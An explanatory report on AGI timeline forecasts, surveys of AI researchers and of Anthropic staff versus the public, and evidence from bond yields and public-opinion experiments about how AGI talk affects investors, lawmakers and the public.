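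In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) says he largely agreed with METR's findings before having second thoughts. He argues that faster AI research is evidence only about AI research. To build AI that beats experts in every field, companies may need data from outside computing, and collecting it could take a long time however good the AI researchers are. He also thinks that more computing power for experiments probably caused some of Anthropic's speedup. If so, part of the speedup would end when the supply of chips stopped growing. The choice between early and late dates depends mainly on whether skill at research spreads quickly to everything else.

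Other people changed their forecasts in the same weeks. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano is a respected researcher, but he joined OpenAI's board in September, so he no longer counts as an outsider.

### Surveys of researchers

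The survey of nearly 500 AI researchers that AI Now cited came from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. Most respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. Salvaggio (2025) also uses the survey in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* to argue that policymakers have accepted the companies' hype.

That answer concerns method and includes no date. A researcher could think that scaling alone will fail and still expect AGI within five years, because they expect someone to find the missing idea. Sutskever's 2017 forecast to Musk likewise depended on someone finding the right algorithm. The survey is still evidence against executives' claims that more chips and data would be enough. But the survey answer will be hard to score, because companies have changed their training methods as they scaled up, and people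 will disagree about whether the latest models still use the "current approaches" of 2025.

AI Impacts, a research group, ran a much larger survey in 2023, with answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. They gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When asked about the full automation of every occupation, they put the even chance at 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same ability, so the change in wording moved the date by 69 years. A gap between executives' and researchers' forecasts therefore means little unless both groups answered the same question.

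Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects other criticisms. Half the respondents put the chance that AI would lead to human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, at 5% or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the scientific society, read the questions and declined to take part because some asked respondents to assume that someone would eventually build a machine better than people at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, objecting that the survey never specified how AI would cause extinction. Critics also pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from effective altruists, whose movement tries to do the most good with its resources and worries a great deal about AI.

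Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers are concerned about extinction, and that one survey should include the question. She also said she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against her own side. The funding is a reason to read the questions carefully, which anyone can do, but it doesn't explain why so many researchers with no connection to the movement chose 5% or more.

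Dietterich's refusal points to a more serious problem. The group invited about 20,000 researchers, and only about one in seven answered. If people who find the questions silly don't respond, the answers will make the field look more worried, and probably more confident that AGI is coming, than it is. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face also ignored her invitation, but only because she doesn't usually answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspects the survey overrepresents junior researchers with time to spare.

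### Anthropic's staff and the American public

Anthropic avoided one of these problems by asking its employees and the public largely the same survey questions. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults.

A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that in August 2026 Anthropic polled 1,334 employees from every department and the polling company Morning Consult questioned 10,980 adults online. The researchers weighted the public's answers to match the population but did not weight the employees' answers. They asked when AI would be able to match a skilled professional at eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level discovery, whether or not anyone would use it for those tasks.

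Members of the public could answer "don't know", and 12% to 21% did, depending on the question. The researchers left those answers out. Including them lowers the share of all adults who expected a Nobel-level discovery to between 31% and 34%. Employees could skip a question but had no "don't know" option.

Both groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. They disagreed about what would come next:

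| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own work that AI could do by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their work by 2030 | 5% | Over half |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% | 59% |
| Economic growth in 2030 implied by the median answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

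(The second and third rows cover only adults with jobs, and the fourth only those who use AI at work.)

The growth figures come from putting people's answers into Anthropic's own economic model, so they depend partly on that model. Still, 5.4% would be extraordinary growth for the United States. By this measure, ordinary Americans also expect AI to transform the economy, and Anthropic's staff expect it to do so on an unprecedented scale.

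Employees seem to have been more accurate about discovery. OpenAI disclosed the Navier–Stokes solution the month after the survey. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but few discoveries would matter more to a field. When Morning Consult asked another 7,613 adults in late September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen from 39% to 44%. Respondents may have been reacting to the new results, to the executives who had just announced that AGI had arrived, or to both.

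### Why insiders and outsiders disagree

Employees might expect more from AI because their shares will be worth more if it succeeds. The survey took place two months before Anthropic published its prospectus. Because the poll was internal, employees had little reason to misstate their views, so self-interest would have mostly influenced what they believed. But in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. This doesn't fit the self-interest explanation well, because employees who wanted to feel good about their shares might be expected to play down such a harm.

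Another explanation, which Anthropic's researchers prefer, is better information. They think that the two groups reason about the economy in similar ways but have had different experiences with AI. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Someone who sees that every day has evidence that most people lack. This explanation also flatters the company, since it implies that everyone else will agree once they have the same evidence.

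The companies may also attract people who already believed in AGI. Salvaggio describes AGI research as a filter that "sorts believers from unbelievers", because few students train for a career they consider impossible. If so, the 91% reflects whom Anthropic hires, and would have been high even if its models had been disappointing. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, distinguishes the company's true believers from people who hoped to profit when it went public. The second group would have been selected for their interest in money instead.

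Finally, employees may pick up their expectations from one another. New recruits who regularly hear coworkers discuss when AGI will arrive, rather than whether it will, will probably start to talk the same way, even if they own no shares and have seen no secret models. Sarma and colleagues found that people at the same company often disagree sharply about AGI, which suggests that culture doesn't control what they think, though it could still shift the whole range of opinion toward earlier dates.

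### Comparisons that could separate the causes

Former employees who own no shares are an obvious group to ask, because they know nearly as much as their old colleagues and no longer gain from a high share price. The best-known examples still expect AI to advance very fast. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before he was entitled to any of its shares, though he kept his shares in OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticize it, although he expected this to cost him his shares. But both men became well known because they were alarmed. A fair comparison would include people who left quietly for ordinary reasons, and it would need to be done soon after they left, before their knowledge went out of date.

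Shareholdings also vary among people who still work at the same company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) cites the investor Paul Kedrosky, who estimates that half of Anthropic's employees have been there for less than about nine months and argues that employees have gained very unequally from its shares. Two engineers who started the same job a few weeks apart, one just before a funding round and one just after, could have very different fortunes despite seeing the same models and having the same colleagues. If the richer engineers consistently expected AGI sooner, money would be the most likely reason. Comparing early employees with recent ones would work less well, because the early ones were also more likely to join out of belief.

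A company could measure selection by asking all applicants for their forecasts, including those who later turn down the job. If nine out of ten already expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, neither shares in the company nor colleagues there can have caused that belief. Asking the same people again after six months would show how much working there had changed their forecasts. If the forecasts moved mainly when people got access to a new model, they were probably learning from it. If the forecasts drifted toward those of their team without a new model, that would suggest the influence of company culture.

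Showing outsiders what insiders see would also test whether information explains the gap between their forecasts. METR's report came close to doing that. Lifland and his coauthors moved their dates earlier after reading it, which suggests that some of the gap came from what outsiders hadn't known, but they were already inclined to expect AGI soon. A better test would be to give the same internal data to the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose median forecast was 2050, and record each member's forecast before and after. If the panel moved most of the way toward Anthropic's staff, information would account for most of the gap. If it hardly moved, either the panel was stubborn or the gap came from the employees' interests, their earlier beliefs or their company's culture.

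## Effects on investors and the public

The gap between insiders' and outsiders' forecasts suggests that years of AGI talk have left many people unconvinced. To work as a company's strategy, though, such talk only has to influence what some people do. Critics say it changes how much money investors provide and which dangers the public and lawmakers worry about.

### Pitches to investors

For a while, AGI was nearly all OpenAI had to offer investors. In May 2019, two months before Microsoft invested, Altman told an audience in San Francisco that the company had no revenue and no idea how it would earn any. He said OpenAI had loosely promised investors that it would build a generally intelligent system and then ask the system how to earn them a return.

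OpenAI later warned investors in writing to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", since it might be hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". The warning protects the company from disappointed investors, but it also suggests that the company they are funding may make money obsolete.

Anthropic made a more conventional pitch. According to TechCrunch, the company predicted in its 2023 pitch deck that its models could "begin to automate large portions of the economy" and that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Investors who believed this had to invest early to avoid missing out.

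Stargate, announced at the White House in January 2025, was a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX to invest $500 billion in American data centers over four years. SoftBank's Masayoshi Son said AGI was coming very soon, but the companies also promised jobs and national security, so people could support the project without believing in AGI.

Audrey Mocle of Open MIC, a nonprofit that works on corporate accountability in technology, calls AGI "a marketing tool and investment pitch" in *Artificial general intelligence*, a March 2025 warning to investors. She reports that AI accounted for 46.4% of the value of all venture capital deals in 2024, and that five large technology companies spent an estimated $197 billion on AI infrastructure that year. Mocle argues that AI companies' valuations depend on the doubtful idea that deep learning will keep scaling until it produces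 AGI. Shareholders should therefore ask what those valuations are based on and how the companies plan to make a profit.

Those questions are worth asking, but the figures cover AI in general, including startups that sell ordinary office software and never mention AGI. Mocle also wrote that scaling had reached a plateau, which the models of 2026 contradict.

One of Mocle's examples suggests that investors weren't thinking mainly about AGI. Six days after the Stargate announcement, technology shares lost about $1 trillion because DeepSeek had built a strong model cheaply. Investors who cared only about how soon AGI would arrive should have welcomed a cheaper way to build good models, but shareholders seem to have worried that AI companies would buy fewer chips or charge lower prices.

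These pitches show that companies used AGI to raise money, but not that investors invested because of it. Some, like Son, already believed in AGI, and Anthropic's later investors could see its revenue growing very fast. AGI talk can also attract money from investors who think the speaker is probably wrong. To use invented numbers, an investor who puts in $1 billion might see a 5% chance that AGI will make the stake worth $50 billion. Even if the stake is worthless otherwise, its expected value is $2.5 billion.

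### What interest rates could reveal

A startup needs only a few enthusiastic investors, so its fundraising is weak evidence of what investors in general believe. The government bond market provides better evidence because it is enormous and its borrowers don't sell AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that long-term interest rates would be much higher if lenders expected AI to transform the economy or kill everyone.

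People save partly because they expect to need the money later. If they expect to be far richer in ten years, they have less reason to save now, and if they expect to be dead, they have no reason at all. Either belief makes lenders scarcer, so borrowers have to pay more. A standard formula for the real interest rate, which is the rate after subtracting expected inflation, captures this:

*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*

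Here *ρ* is impatience (people's preference for having things sooner), *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction, and *g* is the growth of consumption per person. The curvature, *γ*, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. At a curvature of 1, someone who consumes twice as much gets half as much benefit from one more dollar.

With impatience of 1%, no extinction risk, a curvature of 1 and growth of 2%, the real rate is 1% + 0% + 2% = 3%. If people expect growth of 10% instead, the rate rises to 11%. A yearly extinction risk of 8% with 2% growth would also give 11%, so one couldn't tell from a high rate alone whether lenders expected faster growth or a greater risk of extinction.

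Chow and his coauthors define a transformation as growth of at least 30% a year, which would put the real interest rate at 31%. In an earlier blog post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real rates in their historical data had never gone above 5%, and that the American 30-year real rate was only 1.6% at the end of 2022. They concluded that either AGI was a long way off or the bond market was badly wrong. If the market was wrong, anyone who recognized it could make a fortune by betting that rates would rise.

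#### How much doubt the formula allows

These examples assume that everyone is certain about the future. When people are uncertain, bond prices depend mostly on the futures in which they stay relatively poor, because that is when they value the payout most. The table applies this reasoning to hypothetical probabilities, with growth of 2% if the transformation doesn't happen.

| Chance that 30% growth starts now and lasts | 10-year real rate | 30-year real rate |
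|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 9.3% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 31% | 31% |

Thirty years of 30% annual growth would make people thousands of times richer, so the payout from a 30-year bond would mean almost nothing to them. But a 10% chance of that future lowers the bond's price by only about 10%, which adds about a third of a percentage point to its annual yield. Low interest rates are therefore strong evidence that lenders don't confidently expect a transformation soon, but weak evidence that they dismiss the possibility.

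#### Whether the formula fits real behavior

In data from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth, as the formula predicts. The effect of extinction risk is harder to test because nobody has a record of how that risk changed, so Chow and colleagues cite studies of people whose own life expectancy changed. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect shorter lives, though they concern individuals, not whole economies.

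The growth part has recognized exceptions. If AI keeps inventing goods people badly want, an extra dollar may stay valuable however rich they get, so they would still save. The same is true if people care mainly about being richer than their neighbors. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing", so a single growth rate may leave out what matters to savers.

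Inequality could also weaken the effect, since people who expect AI to take their jobs have good reason to save. Chow and colleagues respond that rich investors have more influence on bond prices, and that growth of 30% would have to benefit most people. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models households that compete to build up wealth before the transformation and finds that this could raise rates long before any breakthrough. A year later, Maresca published another model in which AI progress lowers rates. Since reasonable models can produce either result, the simple formula needs to be tested against how bond markets behave.

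### Bond yields around model releases

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) looked at US government bonds before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. A bond's yield is the return a buyer gets at its current price. Under the formula, yields should have risen if the releases made investors expect much faster growth. Instead, they fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

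To see whether this could be chance, the two economists repeated the calculation 5,000 times with randomly chosen dates. In a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, a result this extreme would occur by chance about 4% of the time, after correcting for testing many bonds at once. With 30 days on each side, it was 13%, which most economists wouldn't consider significant.

The economists then sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts. The typical forecast for AGI moved earlier after 17 releases and later after 13. The fall in yields came mainly with the first group. This fall remained when they allowed for economic news and market volatility, though removing two or three of the releases could make it statistically insignificant.

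The simplest version of the theory, taken literally, implies that each release lowered either expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of extinction or limitless abundance by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to a drop of almost 1.5 points in expected growth, or almost 3 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. It would be odd for investors to become so much more pessimistic about growth because AI was improving faster than expected. Andrews and Farboodi also find these numbers surprisingly large and consider other explanations.

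Good news about AI could raise the value of US government bonds for several reasons. Investors who gain from AI may put some of their new wealth into safe bonds, and ordinary savers who fear for their wages may save more. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig, offers a third explanation: faster growth raises tax revenue much more than government spending, so the government is better able to pay its debts. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would make US government debt worth $1.3 trillion more. But if investors saw the debt as safer, the price of insurance against an American default should also have fallen around AI model releases, and Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern of that kind.

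Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. But the tax explanation requires only 0.1 points of added growth, which an ordinary useful technology might provide. If the tax explanation is right, bond traders may be reacting to AI without giving AGI much thought.

#### A replication that complicates the result

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) repeated the study with 47 models, including 23 "open-weight" ones that anyone can download and modify. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around releases of closed models, as before, but rose by about the same amount around releases of open ones. Together, the releases had almost no effect on yields.

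The two kinds of model use similar technology, so Björkegren suspects that investors care about who will profit from it or how it will spread. The dates might also coincide with unrelated events that move markets. In this larger sample, whether Metaculus forecasts for AGI moved earlier or later made no meaningful difference, which weakens the claim that bond investors were responding to news about AGI.

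Both studies measure reactions to model releases, which come with test scores, prices and publicity, so neither isolates the effect of AGI talk. A more direct test would use statements made without a new product, such as Altman's January 2025 claim that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, or Huang's remark to Lex Fridman. If yields and share prices didn't move after a few dozen such statements, investors were probably ignoring them or had already heard similar claims.

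### Where interest rates stood in late 2026

Interest rates had risen a lot by the time Brockman welcomed the AGI era. In the autumn, the yield on 10-year US government bonds reached 5.34%, the highest since 2002. The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026) reports that strategists at the bank ING blamed the rise mainly on inflation and government deficits. They attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through investors' expectations of faster growth.

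That figure is one bank's estimate, and others divide the blame differently. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, links the rise in real yields across major economies to heavy borrowing by both AI companies and governments. Brooks (2026), in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, argues that figures for American saving and investment point overwhelmingly to the budget deficit. He adds that officials in Washington like the AI explanation because it distracts from the deficit.

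AI companies' borrowing can raise interest rates even if none of their lenders believe in AGI. The companies compete with other borrowers for the same savings, so a company that borrows to build data centers because its executives expect AGI also pushes up rates for governments and homebuyers.

By December 3, the 10-year Treasury yield had fallen to 5.07%, according to Yicai's *美债价格在非农前夜冲高回落* (2026). Inflation-protected bonds, which measure the real rate more directly, yielded 2.93% over 10 years and 3.31% over 30. Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026) reports that markets fully expected the Federal Reserve to raise its own rate on December 9, which is an ordinary reason for yields to be high.

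The 30-year real rate had therefore risen by about 1.7 percentage points since the end of 2022. If AI caused a fifth of that rise, or 0.34 points, then by the formula lenders might expect the economy to grow about a third of a point faster each year, which would be a good result for an ordinary technology. They might instead see roughly a 10% chance of explosive growth. The rate would be the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it whether AGI talk has persuaded them.

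The 30-year real interest rate can show that most lenders don't share the confidence of many people who work in AI. The rate was 2.75% in March 2026, when Mercatus Center recorded *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). Halperin said this was the highest in 20 or 25 years but far below what it would be if investors believed "what the people in San Francisco believe". The rate has risen by little more than half a point since then, despite extraordinary AI results that autumn.

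### Why share prices are harder to read

An AI company can become extremely valuable without AGI, so its share price is a less reliable measure of belief in AGI than it may seem. Anthropic's offering price valued it at $1.5 trillion, about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. If its revenue grew to $250 billion, a little under four times that level, and it kept a fifth as profit, the price would be 30 times its profits. Investors have often paid that much for successful technology companies. Halperin thinks AI companies could make a lot of money in something like the boom of the late 1990s without economic growth reaching 30%.

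Belief in AGI could lower share prices. Fear of extinction would, because investors would not expect to live to collect their dividends. Belief in enormous growth might too, because it raises interest rates, which makes future profits worth less today. Leaving risk aside, a share whose dividends grow with the economy is worth its next dividend divided by *r* − *g*, where *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the growth rate. With a utility curvature of 2, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 5%, and the share is worth about 33 times its dividend. Growth of 10% gives a rate of 21%, and the share is worth about 9 times its dividend. With a curvature of 1, the higher interest rate and the faster dividend growth cancel out. An AI company could still gain if its profits grew much faster than the economy.

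Andrews and Farboodi also checked the S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares. Apart from a few days early in their study period, neither moved unusually around model releases, even when the news about AI progress was good.

Huang and Brockman announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, but an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over the next two months, according to the financial site 24/7 Wall St. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending and political resistance to data centers. During the same slump, Anthropic sold its shares above the expected price range, which suggests that investors judged companies separately.

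In February 2026 the research firm Citrini published an essay, written as if from June 2028, about an economy in which companies had replaced office workers with AI and consumers had stopped spending. It went viral, and some people blamed it for a fall in the stock market. The timing fits, but a single case could be a coincidence. If the essay did cause the fall, a gloomy prediction about AI cost investors money, which weakens the claim that frightening talk reliably raises the value of AI companies.

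### Experiments on the public

If talk of extinction distracts people from bias, misinformation and lost jobs, those who have just read about extinction should worry less about these harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read headlines about its present harms or its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then compared how much each group worried about different risks.

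The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come "at the expense of alertness to present problems". She does not seem to have wanted to defend warnings of extinction, which she called "sci-fi doom" on social media. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* objects to that description, but argues that any bias she had would have favored the opposite result.

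This is good evidence against a simple form of the distraction charge, in which each person has a fixed amount of worry and fear of extinction uses it up. It doesn't show what years of coverage might do. The participants read a few headlines and answered questions soon afterward, and they could worry about two things without giving anything up. Newspapers have limited space, so putting extinction on the front page means leaving out another story. To study that kind of competition, researchers could give people a limited budget to divide among AI risks, or let them choose which articles to read over several weeks.

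Warnings of extinction may also be a poor way to get the public to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't easily connect extinction with their own lives. They say messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more, and they report that a test of messages on 1,063 people supported this. They want to mobilize the public, so they have a practical reason to find out which messages work.

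Their result could support either side of the argument about strategy. A company that wanted to frighten voters into demanding strict rules for its rivals would do better to talk about jobs. But one that wanted to seem responsible without provoking much opposition might find extinction a convenient subject, because people can worry about it without doing anything.

#### Whether danger sells

The charge of fear marketing implies instead that a warning makes the product seem more capable or more valuable. Worry is a poor measure of this, because someone who reads that an AI model could help destroy the world might decide that the model must be powerful, that the company is reckless, or that the whole story is nonsense. Only the first reaction would help sell the model.

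Researchers could test this by giving business customers the same description and test results for an AI model, and adding a warning about extinction for half of them. They would then ask the customers how capable they thought the model was, how much they would pay for it and whether they trusted the company. A third group should read an equally striking claim about benefits, because any dramatic claim might attract attention. Investors would need a separate test, since a customer who finds a product too dangerous to use might still want shares in the company that makes it.

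The prices people actually pay would be better evidence than surveys of how much they value a dangerous model. Survey respondents can easily call such a model impressive, but a customer who buys it has to explain the choice to an employer and perhaps to an insurer.

### From public attitudes to legislation

Even if AGI talk doesn't distract the public, it might distract lawmakers, who have time for only so many hearings and bills. A senator may remain as worried about biased hiring software as before but spend the year on superintelligence. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments measure worry, so they can't rule out this effect on lawmakers.

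Evidence about lawmakers' agendas is less rigorous. The Senate hearings Leach examined and the official documents Kayser-Bril examined show which subjects came up, but seeing AI improve would have been enough to make officials discuss catastrophe more. Neither source shows what officials would have worked on otherwise.

A better study would record the subjects of AI hearings and bills in many legislatures before and after the warnings of May 2023. If the warnings distracted lawmakers, the legislatures that talked most about extinction should have seen fewer bills on bias, privacy and copyright, or at least slower growth in them. If bills on both kinds of risk increased together, the warnings may have drawn attention to AI in general. Researchers would also have to check which bills passed, because companies can tolerate hearings that don't lead to laws.

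Voters' attitudes could still affect lawmakers in the longer term. If people keep worrying more about present harms than about extinction, politicians who want their votes have a reason to continue working on those harms, whatever executives say in hearings.
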